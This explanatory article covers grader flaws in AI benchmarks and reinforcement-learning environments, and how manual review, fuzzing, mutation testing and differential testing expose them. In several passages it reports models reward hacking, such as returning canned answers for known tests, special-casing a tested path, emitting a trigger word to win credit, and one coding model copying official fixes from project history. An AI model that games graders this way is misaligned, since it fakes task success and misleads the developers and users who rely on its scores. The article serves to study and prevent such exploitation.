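# Grader flaws that manual review finds and automated probing misses

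## Graders and the ways they go wrong

A grader decides whether an AI system's answer to a task earns credit. It may be a suite of software tests, a script that compares numbers, or a person or language model applying written criteria. AI developers use graders in benchmarks, where the verdicts add up to a published score, and in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts a task many times and the training procedure strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Graders make mistakes in both settings. Developers look for these mistakes by having people read the task and its grader, and increasingly by automated probing, in which software or another AI model produces answers and records how the grader scores them. The argument for reading is that some flaws are visible only to someone who knows what the task is for. Audits from 2026 support part of that argument and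 count against another part. There is older evidence on much the same question from software security, where researchers have compared manual review with automated tools on the same code.

### The parts of a task

Barber and Denain, who collected accounts from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe a task as a prompt plus a grader, set inside an environment. The prompt is the text instruction the model receives. The environment is the set of actions the model can take and everything that determines their effects, such as files, a database or a simulated website. In a typical coding task, the prompt asks for a bug fix, the environment holds the code and the tools, and the grader runs the project's tests.

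Most tasks also come with a reference solution, an answer that the task's author supplies and that is assumed to be correct. Coding researchers often call it the gold patch. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends one for every task, because a working answer that passes the grader proves that the task is solvable and the grader is set up correctly. However, this test covers only one right answer and no wrong ones, and the reference may itself be flawed. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found 15 cases in one agent's training data where the agent's patch followed the written instruction more closely than the reference did.

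Settling whether any given answer is right takes an oracle, a source of truth separate from the grader. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, treat it as a hypothetical perfect grader, often too expensive to run in training or impossible to build, which is why developers put a cheaper and imperfect one in its place. (Some benchmark teams use "oracle" for the reference solution. That is only one right answer, and it cannot settle the status of the others.)

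### From verdict to reward

In the usual arrangement the model makes several attempts at the same instruction and the grader gives each a reward *r* of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then compares each attempt with its group:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and A_i is the attempt's advantage. The algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt gets the same reward, the group provides no training signal.

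A false accept is a wrong answer that the grader passes, and a false reject is a correct answer that it fails. Most papers call these "false positives" and "false negatives". A grader prone to false accepts is too lenient, and one prone to false rejects is too strict. A hypothetical group of four attempts, two right and two wrong, shows how one error of either kind changes the advantages.

| Grader's behaviour | Attempt 1 (right) | Attempt 2 (right) | Attempt 3 (wrong) | Attempt 4 (wrong) |
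|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| False accept of attempt 3 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| False reject of attempt 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

A false accept gives wrong behaviour the same reward as right behaviour, while a false reject penalises a right answer as much as a wrong one.

How much harm follows depends on whether the errors have a pattern. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, write ρ⁺ for the rate of false accepts among wrong answers and ρ⁻ for the rate of false rejects among right ones. If errors strike at random, the expected reward is

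E[r | r\*] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r\*

where r\* is the reward that an oracle would give. Comparison within the group removes the constant ρ⁺, so what remains is the true signal, shrunk by the factor 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. A grader with 10% false accepts and 20% false rejects still pushes the model the right way, at about 70% of the strength.

Real graders' errors are seldom random. Egashira and colleagues trained two small models on decimal arithmetic and planted specific errors in the grader. When the grader rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format, the models dropped the format and reached about the same accuracy as with a sound grader, but took longer. When it passed any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound grader. Passing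 any answer that contained "Certainly" did less damage, leaving accuracy at 64.3%, since a model can open with that word and still do the arithmetic. The share of false accepts at the start of training did not predict these outcomes.

Those are planted errors, and the evidence on naturally occurring ones is thinner and more mixed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment that trained models on test suites known to pass some wrong programs. It found only a bounded average effect on held-out problems, which Rajan puts at 0.20 points, but the models had just 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps. By contrast, *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a study in which making half of the training graders too permissive reduced true capability by 7 points. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026)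 cautions that its results do not establish that false accepts are intrinsically worse than false rejects. The safest reading is that a false accept is dangerous when the model can learn to trigger it, and that nobody yet knows how often this happens in full-scale training.

False rejects do serious damage to benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…". Anthropic reports that the score rose to 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up.

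### Kinds of flaw

Advocates of manual review credit it above all with four kinds of flaw. A fifth, in the machinery around the grader, belongs beside them.

A specification gap is a requirement that the author wants but the grader does not check, and the instruction may not state it either. In one task in Rajan's sample, an agent's patch to a web library passed the tests even though it set a cookie for every subdomain when the user had chosen the option meant to prevent this.

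An unstated assumption is a requirement that the grader or the reference solution enforces but the instruction never mentions. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check only one location. An agent that saves a working script elsewhere fails. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which describes a workflow for auditing the same benchmark, classifies such cases as "instruction–verification mismatch". METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found a similar mismatch in some of its own tasks, which asked agents to reach a stated score while the grader required them to exceed it. As a result, models that ignored the stated goal did better than models that followed it.

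Exploitable task framing is wording that can fairly be read as allowing a shortcut. Barber and Denain give "fixing a bug so that unit tests pass" as a typical assignment. A model that recognises the tests' inputs and returns canned answers has arguably followed that instruction. Rajan found a rewarded patch that special-cased the exact path its test checked.

A rubric loophole is a criterion that an answer can meet without having the quality it is meant to measure. For example, Anthropic's sample rubric for a customer-support agent includes the line "Agent showed empathy for customer's frustration", which an agent could meet by opening every reply with the same stock apology.

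An infrastructure flaw is a fault that lets a submission read the answers or alter the grader or its output. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) list recurring forms that include an agent and grader sharing one environment, answers that ship with the test, and a grader that relies on output the agent can change. They report that the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 got roughly a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, by copying official fixes from the project's history. Copying the fixes would have worked even if the tests had been flawless.

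### A grader that compares five counts

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of graders, includes an audit of those in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents. One of them illustrates the specification gap. It scores an ETL (extract, transform, load) pipeline, a program that takes raw records from one system, cleans them and writes them to another. The grader compares five aggregate counts but doesn't check which customer each transaction belongs to, so a pipeline that files every transaction under "unknown customer" gets full marks.

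The figures and count names below are invented. In this example, ten of the 1,000 valid transactions lack a customer number and belong in the catch-all record.

| Quantity | Correct pipeline | Wrong pipeline | Compared by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows read | 1,050 | 1,050 | yes |
| Malformed rows dropped | 20 | 20 | yes |
| Duplicates removed | 30 | 30 | yes |
| Transactions loaded | 1,000 | 1,000 | yes |
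| Customers loaded | 120 | 120 | yes |
| Transactions linked to the right customer | 990 | 0 | no |
| Transactions under "unknown customer" | 10 | 1,000 | no |

The first five rows match, so both pipelines earn a reward of 1. But the second database attributes every purchase to one unknown customer, so it can't show which customers spent the most. The grader runs as coded, without crashing or making a wrong comparison. Security specialists call the equivalent in ordinary software a business-logic flaw, where a program works as coded but its rules permit abuse. A model in training would also have an incentive to exploit the false accept, because it could skip matching transactions to customers, which is probably the laborious part of the job, without losing any reward.

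In the Veritas audit, a language model reported this suspected flaw after reading the grader's source code, though it looks like the sort that only a thoughtful human reader would catch. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they also ran this wrong answer against the real grader. Like most of the audit's listed findings, this one makes a grader too lenient; 91 do so, while 29 make one too strict.

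### Ways of looking for flaws

In the simplest form of manual review, a person reads the instruction, the reference solution and the grader, and asks which correct answers would fail and which wrong ones would pass. Reviewers often also read transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did. Anthropic's rule is not to take any score at face value until someone has read transcripts.

Fuzzing feeds a program many generated inputs and watches for failures that a machine can recognise, such as crashes. When the program is a grader, the inputs are answers. Mutation testing makes small changes to a correct solution, or to the grader, and checks whether the changes are detected. A typical finding is that a reference solution still passes with one step removed.

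An exploit agent is an AI agent told to get the highest score without doing the task. Other models read the instruction, the grader's code and sometimes the reference solution, and look for places where these disagree. Static analysis, a technique from software security, searches source code for faulty patterns without running it. Wang and colleagues added it to their exploit agent and found that fixed patterns are poor at catching logic errors.

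A flaw found by any method is only suspected until someone confirms it. Adjudication is a person's decision on whether a suspected flaw is real, and it can depend on the same knowledge of the task's purpose that reviewers use in manual review.

### Benchmarks as evidence about training

Most of the published evidence concerns benchmarks, because developers keep their training tasks largely private. It also applies to training tasks, because the two kinds are built alike and often by the same firms. Barber and Denain report that one environment can serve either purpose, and an employee of a company that sells environments estimated that demand for training is perhaps 10 to 20 times demand for benchmarking. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise introduces models cheating on evaluations by reference to reward hacking, the same behaviour in training.

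*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) documents grader errors in both directions in TMax, a collection of training environments. Leaked answers and missing checks reward unfinished work, while wrong reference answers and over-specified checks fail good work. Rajan examined the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent trained on 5,016 recorded attempts, each kept because its patch passed the task's tests. Rajan ran 873 of those patches beside the reference fix. For 19.4% of them, the two gave different results on a case that the instruction describes, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the patches to be plainly wrong fixes. The figure for a second training set was 5.4%. These figures are rough, since no person labelled any of the cases and three model reviews of the first set ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%, but they show that lenient graders reach training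 data.

A false accept inflates a benchmark score once, but in training the algorithm reinforces the behavior that earned it, so later attempts repeat that behavior more often. The answers being graded also change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based grader that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% after the model producing them became stronger. They conclude that audits on a fixed set of answers may understate how often a model in training finds exploitable false accepts, though no one has measured this directly.

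Benchmark audits probably overstate how many graders that reject every attempt survive into training. Barber and Denain's interviewees want a task to have a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, because a model learns nothing from a task that no attempt passes. A grader that rejects everything would fail that requirement. Benchmarks have no such filter, so an impossible task can stay in one for years and lower every model's score.

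## Why automated probes need a separate judge of correctness

When a grader passes an answer from an automated probe, either the answer is right or the grader has made a false accept, and the probe's record looks the same in both cases. So a probe can report a false accept only when a source other than the grader shows that the answer is wrong. Much of what a probe can find depends on that source.

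Software testers have the same difficulty with ordinary programs and call it the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, use "test oracle" for any procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour, so a grader counts as one too. By then, researchers had worked for nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically but had paid much less attention to checking the outputs.

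### What an oracle adds

Barr and colleagues' "ground truth" is much like the hypothetical perfect grader that Egashira and colleagues assume. Barr and colleagues call a test oracle sound if it accepts only what is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A grader's false accepts are therefore failures of soundness, and its false rejects are failures of completeness.

Their definition also allows an oracle to give no verdict on some inputs. A probe that compares a grader with an oracle therefore has six possible results.

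| | Oracle: answer is right | Oracle: answer is wrong | Oracle: no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes it | Agreement | Suspected false accept | Nothing learned |
| Grader fails it | Suspected false reject | Agreement | Nothing learned |

The errors are only suspected, because any oracle short of the ground truth can also be wrong. The last column matters as much, because a probe that reports no flaws may have tested a good grader or used an oracle that seldom gives a verdict.

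### Crashes and contradictions

The easiest oracle to use is a crash. Barr and colleagues call it implicit because it relies on general knowledge that applies to nearly every program. It needs no description of what the program is for, so fuzzing can use it on any number of random inputs. In a grader, a crash can expose a script that cannot parse a legitimate answer, although a crash on a meaningless answer does no harm if the answer then fails. Crashes don't help security scanners find abuse that business rules permit, because such abuse doesn't crash the program.

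A tester can also look for contradictions between runs. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes eˣ. Its results for 0.3 and −0.3 should multiply to 1, which a tester can check without knowing either correct value. For a grader, the simplest such check is whether the same answer always gets the same verdict. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the model that grades MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. Given identical input twice, at the least random setting, the model changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks. In each of those 72 pairs, one verdict must be wrong, though the comparison cannot show which. The model also broke its written rule that numbers may be up to 5% off. It failed values 4% off on 100 tasks and passed values 6% off on 40.

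None of this exposes the flaw in the ETL grader, which runs without error and gives the wrong pipeline the same verdict every time.

### Answers known by construction

A probe can instead build an answer already known to be right or wrong. For example, an empty answer should fail any task that requires work. Zhang and colleagues found that doing nothing earned full marks on 23 airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The reference solution leaves the database unchanged on those tasks, and the grader checks only the database.

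Submitting an empty answer detects only extreme leniency. The ETL grader would reject an empty pipeline because it loads no rows. Mutation testing of the reference solution can find subtler flaws. Removing the step that matches transactions to customers produces exactly the wrong pipeline in the example, and the grader passes it. But the grader also passes the pipeline made by removing a line that prints a progress message, and that pipeline is still correct. Both pipelines come from deleting part of the reference solution and both pass, so a separate judge of correctness is needed to tell which one reveals a flaw in the grader.

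Zhang and colleagues made 133 answers to Terminal-Bench tasks by cutting the reference script short or corrupting its output, and the official tests accepted 44. Fifteen of the 44 had the same effect as the reference, and the researchers judged the rest by hand. In all, 34 met every requirement of the task and 10 were false accepts, so counting all 44 as grader flaws would have been wrong about three times in four. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, removing one line from the official fix still earned full marks on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of these the line was a comment or documentation. The researchers therefore reported only the 36 of 106 tasks where removing a whole block of changes still earned full marks.

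Wrong answers written by a model still need a separate judge of correctness. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) examines answers that a model was asked to make fluent but incorrect, for use in testing model judges. Some of these answers may be correct, or wrong in a way that wasn't intended, so a person has to read them.

A probe can also construct correct answers, for instance by adding a harmless read-only step to the reference. A grader that rejects one is too strict. The grader did not reject such an answer on any τ²-bench task, while the MCP-Atlas judge rejected a correct paraphrase on 47 tasks. However, these variants stay close to the reference and seldom resemble the different but valid approach another solver might take.

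### Disagreement with the reference solution

Some programs compute answers that nobody knows beforehand. Testers check such a program against a pseudo-oracle, which is an independently written version of it, and investigate where the two disagree. The reference solution can be the pseudo-oracle for a grader's tasks. In the ETL example, when both pipelines run on the same records, the transactions they load differ in 990 of 1,000 rows. Comparing the outputs reveals this without anyone having to decide in advance that the customer column matters.

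The comparison also picks up harmless differences. For example, a correct pipeline that labels its catch-all record "guest" would differ from the reference in ten rows. A tool called PatchDiff runs AI-written patches beside the official fix to find those that behave differently. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing patches as incorrect and could not judge most of them either way.

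Agreement among accepted programs is also weak evidence of correctness. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) uses it as an oracle for only one benchmark, and adds a human audit because there is no proof that the programs meet the specification.

### The instruction as a model reads it

The instruction describes behaviour that no test checks. Barr and colleagues wrote that such documents are often partial and ambiguous, and in 2015 testers mostly left them to human readers. A language model can now read an instruction and write a test for each requirement.

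The weak point of an automated probe is its expected result. *Nexus* (2025) asked GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, to write tests from the task descriptions in seven benchmarks, then traced each faulty test to its cause by hand. On every benchmark, about 80% or more of the faulty tests had a wrong expected output rather than a bad input. These figures do not show how often a current model errs, but they suggest that choosing an input is easier than working out the correct output.

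Showing a model the code can make the tests it writes less reliable. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reviews evidence that model-written tests tend to capture what a program does rather than what its author intended. In one study it cites, tests written from faulty code reproduced the faults, and the share of faults they detected fell from 25% to about 14%. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), a pilot study, withheld the code and found that the expected results models wrote agreed better with the written requirements than with the system's actual behaviour. An auditor of graders would want expected results that follow the requirements in this way, but the study is small and its findings are preliminary.

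For the ETL task, a model can write a test for the link between each transaction and its customer if the instruction asks the solver to keep it. If the instruction asks only for the cleaned records to go into the new database, the model may or may not infer that the link is required.

### A person who knows the intent

Barr and colleagues write that when the other oracles fall short, the last source of judgment is a person, who may know informal specifications, norms and facts about the field. An analyst who ordered the ETL pipeline to find out which customers spend the most would reject a database with only one customer in it, whatever the instruction contained.

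People are slow to judge correctness and can be wrong. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment with Daikon, a tool that guesses a program's rules by watching it run, in which people misclassified half of the incorrect rules. People also take longer to interpret strange machine-made inputs. Even so, knowing the program's purpose makes a person useful here. Researchers who sent test results to crowd workers had to supply enough documentation for the workers to tell correct results from incorrect ones. A hired reviewer who sees only the task's files has the same text as a model reviewer, plus their own knowledge of the field.

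### Nested behaviours and witness tests

Yao and colleagues built TestJack, an automated auditor of coding benchmarks that uses both the instruction and the reference solution. Their notation makes it possible to work out what such a combination can reach. T₀ is the benchmark's set of tests, P is the prompt (the instruction) and G is the reference solution. B( ) is the set of behaviours that each one fixes: what the tests assert, what the prompt requires openly or by implication, and what the reference does when someone runs it. In a well-formed task the sets nest:

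B(T₀) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

The tests check B(T₀), which is only part of B(P), the behavior the prompt requires. The reference does everything the prompt requires, but it also has incidental behavior that the prompt leaves open, such as the wording of an error message. An answer that passes is certain to be right only on B(T₀), so when the tests accept a wrong answer, its error must be in behavior that the prompt requires but the tests don't check.

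To show that a passing answer s is wrong, an auditor needs a witness test t that meets three conditions:

- t checks a requirement of P
- t passes on G
- t fails on s

Tests written from the reference alone could penalize an answer for departing from one of the reference's incidental choices, and the condition about P excludes such tests. If tests are written from the prompt alone, their expected results could be wrong, but running them on G catches these mistakes when the reference is sound.

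In the ETL example, a witness test could count the transactions under "unknown customer" and expect 10. The reference pipeline gives 10 and the wrong one gives 1,000. If the instruction asks for each transaction to keep its customer, all three conditions hold.

For example, one task in the code of Open Library, an online book catalogue, was to move readers' notes from one work to another, preserve any that conflicted with existing notes, and report the number of conflicts. A patch by GPT-5.6 reported one failure however many conflicts there were. The official test missed this because it contained exactly one conflict, but a witness test with several passed on the reference and failed on the patch. Yao and colleagues caution that the prompt's own example mentions "one failure", so they base their verdict on two further tests, one of which shows that the patch leaves behind notes it could have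 moved. Judging the patch therefore depended partly on how to read the prompt, even though the code could be run.

### Where the nesting breaks

An over-strict grader tests for behaviour that the prompt does not require, so a correct answer can fail. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the inclusion B(T₀) ⊆ B(P). TestJack does not check for this flaw because it audits only answers that passed.

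Reversing the procedure to find correct answers that the grader rejects would be harder. Suppose the ETL grader required the catch-all record to have the number 0, which the instruction never mentions. A correct pipeline that uses −1 would fail, and the reference, which uses 0, would pass. Running the reference would not expose the flaw, because the author has already made sure that it passes. The auditor would also have more to prove. One violated requirement is enough to show that an answer is wrong, but to show that an answer was wrongly rejected, an auditor must establish that it violates no requirement or that the check it failed has no basis in the prompt.

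The inclusion B(P) ⊆ B(G) fails when the reference omits something that the prompt requires. A legitimate witness test then fails on the reference, so the auditor discards the test. Rajan reports 15 cases in which an agent's patch followed the instruction more closely than the reference did, which suggests that this happens in practice.

Unwritten intent is harder to judge because nobody can directly observe what a reader can infer from a prompt. Yao and colleagues define Δ(P) as the behaviour that a prompt's author intends and the reference implements, but that a reader cannot infer from the prompt. They use models as the readers. If more than half of the models skip an unstated requirement, Yao and colleagues blame the prompt and do not count the failures. In one task, the prompt left open whether a flag for following the end of a log should be true when automatic scrolling is off, and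 all 30 audited answers took the opposite reading from the reference. They admit the rule is rough, because models may skip a clear requirement that no test rewards, or may share a misreading.

The three conditions of Yao and colleagues imply that automated probing cannot establish a flaw when the author's intent is missing from both the prompt and the reference, a case the paper does not discuss. Suppose the ETL author wanted purchases linked to customers, forgot to write it down, and supplied a reference that also files everything under "unknown customer". A test of the links would check something P does not require, and G would fail it. The prompt, the tests, the reference and the wrong answer are consistent with one another, so comparing them cannot produce a witness. A model familiar with such databases might guess that something is missing, but only the author, or someone else who knows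 what the database is for, could confirm the guess.

### Which oracle should expose which flaw

The table below gives the predictions that follow from this reasoning. They concern what each oracle can confirm once a person or machine has produced an answer that triggers the flaw. Finding that answer is a separate problem, and a machine may do it better than a person. Audits can prove the predictions wrong. For example, the entry for crashes would be mistaken if fuzzing turned up many unstated assumptions without anyone reading the instruction.

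An oracle that judges only answers will not flag copied answers, like those of IQuest-Coder-V1, because they are correct. The copying is visible only in the record of how the model produced them.

| Oracle | Specification gap | Unstated assumption | Exploitable task framing | Rubric loophole | Infrastructure flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or contradiction | No | No | No | No | Only if a crash leaves a passing score |
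| Answer known by construction | Yes, if the change removes the unchecked part | Seldom, through harmless variants | No | Yes, for answers without content | Yes, for an altered grader |
| Disagreement with the reference | Yes, if the reference has the behaviour | No, the reference shares the assumption | Detects the shortcut, but not whether the wording allows it | Seldom, since good answers differ | Yes for an altered grader, no for copied answers |
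| Instruction read by a model | Yes, if the instruction states or clearly implies the requirement | Yes | Partly, since the model may accept the shortcut reading | Partly | No |
| Person who knows the intent | Yes | Yes, unless the assumption seems too obvious to notice | Yes | Yes | Only with knowledge of the machinery or the transcript |

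## Fuzzing and mutation testing of graders

Fuzzing and mutation testing of a grader both start from an answer the auditor already knows to be right or wrong, usually the reference solution, and change it. In fuzzing, most changes should leave the verdict unchanged or shift it in a direction set by the grader's written rules. In mutation testing, the changes should turn a right answer into a wrong one. The auditor then collects the verdicts that differ from what was expected.

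A fuzzer for ordinary programs can send random bytes, since any crash is informative. A grader almost always correctly fails random bytes, so the auditor learns little from them. The useful inputs are close variants of an answer that passes.

### Fuzzing a grader step by step

The four-step test procedure that Zhang and colleagues ran on MCP-Atlas would suit most graders. All 500 tasks in that benchmark share one model judge, which compares an answer with a list of short factual claims, so a fault in the judge can affect every task.

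1. Submit the reference answer unchanged. Given the reference claims word for word, the judge credited all of them on 475 tasks. On the other 25, an answer copied from the answer key lost marks.
2. Submit identical input again. The verdict changed on 72 tasks, even with the judge's randomness setting at zero. One verdict in each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 72 of the 1,000 verdicts were errors.
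3. Change the wording or the format and keep the content. The judge rejected a correct paraphrase on 47 tasks. For a script that reads files, an auditor would instead reorder columns, round a number or write a date another way, and then check whether the instruction allows that form.
4. Move a number to either side of the stated tolerance. The judge's prompt allows an error of 5%, so a value x should pass against a reference value r when |x − r| / |r| ≤ 0.05. If r is 200, then 208 should pass and 212 should fail. As noted earlier, the judge made errors in both directions.

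At distances of 4% and 6%, it also doesn't matter whether you measure the error against the reference or the submitted value, because 208 passes and 212 fails either way.

The errors in steps 3 and 4 are hard to interpret because the judge can grade the same input differently each time. If the 47 rejected paraphrases include the 25 tasks where the judge also marked down the original wording, paraphrasing accounts for only 22 of the rejections. Some of the tolerance errors may also be noise. Sending each variant ten times would help separate noise from consistent errors. If the judge fails the 4% value every time, it is applying the wrong tolerance, but if it fails the value half the time, it is unreliable near the boundary.

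Fuzzing of this kind is good at finding graders that are inconsistent or too strict about form. It doesn't remove anything the task requires, so it cannot show that a check is missing. The ETL grader from the running example, which compares five counts, would pass all four steps.

### Changing the solution and changing the grader

Mutation testing began as a way to judge the tests of ordinary programs. Testers change a program and call each changed version a mutant. If any test fails on it, the mutant is "killed". If all the tests pass, the mutant survives, and either the tests have a gap or the change did not affect the program's behavior.

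For τ²-bench, the reference solution is a sequence of actions, such as looking up a customer and changing a booking. Zhang and colleagues remove one action, or move one argument to a neighbouring value, to create a near-miss that the grader should fail. They also alter the runs of real agents. In one banking task, they deleted only the call in which the agent logs that it has verified the customer's identity, and its result. The benchmark's own grader failed the altered run. A grader that a language model had written for the same task passed it, because it accepted the customer's date of birth, which still appeared in the conversation, as proof of verification.

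An auditor can also change the grader instead of the answers. Zhang and colleagues delete one check and see whether the verdict on any answer in their collection changes. If none does, the check may be redundant, or the collection may lack an answer that only that check would catch. So this procedure mainly tests the auditor's set of answers. On 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human developers had screened, each deletion changed a verdict, even though the collection held at most three answers per task. These were the reference fix, an empty patch, and the reference fix with one added line missing.

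### The mutation score

The usual summary of a mutation test is the mutation score:

mutation score = K / (M − E)

M is the number of mutants, K is the number that the grader rejects, and E is the number of equivalent mutants, which behave as correctly as the original and should therefore pass. A score of 100% means that the grader rejected every wrong answer in the set.

The ETL pipeline shows how the score works. The reference reads 1,050 rows, drops 20 malformed ones, removes 30 duplicates, and loads 1,000 transactions and 120 customers. Suppose an auditor makes five mutants of the reference.

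| Change to the reference pipeline | Counts that change | Grader | Result is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the removal of duplicates | Duplicates removed 0, transactions loaded 1,030 | Fails it | Wrong |
| Keep the malformed rows | Malformed rows dropped 0, transactions loaded 1,020 | Fails it | Wrong |
| Skip the matching of transactions to customers | None | Passes it | Wrong |
| Multiply every amount by 1.1 | None | Passes it | Wrong |
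| Load the rows in a different order | None | Passes it | Still correct |

The grader kills two of the four wrong mutants, so the score is 2 / (5 − 1), or 50%. For the same grader, an auditor who forgot to exclude the equivalent mutant would report 40%. Another auditor might read the instruction as asking only for cleaned records in the new database, decide that the missing customer links were allowed, count two equivalent mutants, and report 67%.

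Mutation testing of graders runs into the equivalent-mutant problem, in which a mutant survives even though the grader has missed no error. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave the same on every input, and judging equivalence is harder still for graders because an answer can differ from the reference and still be right. A person therefore has to review the surviving mutants.

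None of the five deletions from the ETL grader's checks changes a verdict in the table. Without the check on duplicates, for example, the first mutant still fails because it loads 1,030 transactions. To detect the deletion of the customer count check, the auditor would need a pipeline that loads 119 customers but gets the other four counts right. These five mutants are therefore a poor set. Deleting checks also cannot reveal that the grader never checks customer links, because there is no such check to delete.

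### Near-misses on four benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues applied changes like these to the official graders of several benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks probed | Change to the reference | What the grader passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 146 | One action removed or one argument shifted | At least one near-miss on 33 tasks; on 24 others, an empty answer passes the database comparison |
| DeepSWE | 106 | One block of the official fix removed | At least one incomplete fix on 36 tasks |
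| Terminal-Bench | 33 | Reference script cut short or an output file corrupted | 44 of 133 altered answers, of which 10 were wrong |
| TB-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks | 39 | As for Terminal-Bench | 46 of 146 altered answers, of which 5 were wrong |

On the remaining 89 τ²-bench tasks the grader had what Zhang and colleagues call full power, meaning it passed the reference and two harmless variants and failed the empty answer and every near-miss. On the 33 weaker tasks it caught an average of 53% of the near-misses, so an agent that skips one required action would get full marks almost half the time. The database comparison passes an empty answer on 24 tasks, including the 23 airline tasks described earlier, where doing nothing earns full marks. On the other task the grader also checks the agent's messages for required information.

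DeepSWE is a harder test of the method because its graders are hand-written to accept any implementation with the requested behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues consider them the strongest they examined. Zhang and colleagues describe a fix with a block missing as incomplete by construction, but it can still be correct, since official fixes often include refactoring or other changes that the task does not need. The figure of 36 tasks therefore probably includes some equivalent mutants, though fewer than the single-line count, which included many deleted comments.

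On Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, most of the corrupted answers that the graders accepted were legitimate. The researchers corrupted output files with fixed operations that ignored what the tests check: they multiplied a number by 1.1, removed a record, cut a file to 90% of its length, emptied it, or flipped a comparison in a source file. They also cut the reference scripts short. On Terminal-Bench, 34 of the 44 accepted answers were legitimate. On TB-Science, 18 of the 46 accepted answers had the same effect as the reference, and manual review of the other 28 brought the legitimate total to 41. Only 23% of the accepted answers on Terminal-Bench and 11% on TB-Science revealed a false accept.

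One TB-Science task shows why so many mutants were harmless. It asks for a program that uses ultrasonic signals to locate damage in a metal plate to within 2 cm. The mutants of its reference solution all still found the damage. Changing a comparison from "less than or equal to zero" to "less than zero" had no meaningful effect, and cutting the end off the script that builds the solution removed only settings that matched the defaults.

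The procedure also needs a reference solution that passes. Half of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks dropped out before any mutation, mostly because the reference solution failed the task's own tests or produced no verdict in the researchers' environment. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to their set-up, not to the graders. That is a reasonable default, but if an over-strict grader caused any of them, mutation testing could not have found it.

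### Comparing agents' answers with the reference

Differential testing searches for an input on which an agent's existing answer behaves differently from the reference, so no one has to invent wrong answers. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, applied it to 877 test-passing patches from three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the official fix modified, so they began by running each project's other tests too. These tests showed that 7.8% of the passing patches broke something.

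Their tool, PatchDiff, then looked for differences that no existing test covered:

1. It runs the project's tests and records which functions lead to the code that either patch changed.
2. It picks up to ten of those functions, preferring the ones closest to the change.
3. It shows a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
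4. It repairs tests that fail under both patches, so that their expected results match the reference.
5. It runs each remaining test 20 times under each patch and discards unstable ones.

PatchDiff found that 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the reference. In one case, a mathematics library wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user switched off automatic evaluation. The agent's patch removed the error by skipping the check in that mode. PatchDiff produced a test with an imaginary coordinate, which the reference rejected and the agent's patch accepted.

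Targeting seems to matter here. On a subset of 133 patches, PatchDiff found differences in 56, while two general test generators found none. The comparison somewhat favors PatchDiff, because one of the general generators crashed on most of the patches and the other often could not set up the project's environment.

A patch that behaves differently from the reference is not necessarily wrong. The researchers examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand, reading the issue, the project's code and both patches. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. In one undecided case, the issue reported that a plotting library crashed when it tried to save a figure to a file. Both patches fixed the crash, but after the figure was reloaded, its drawing surface was missing with the agent's patch and available with the reference. Neither the issue nor the project specifies which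 behavior is required, so the researchers could not tell whether the agent was wrong. Better test generation would not settle cases like this, because the tests had already found the difference and the author's intent was still unknown.

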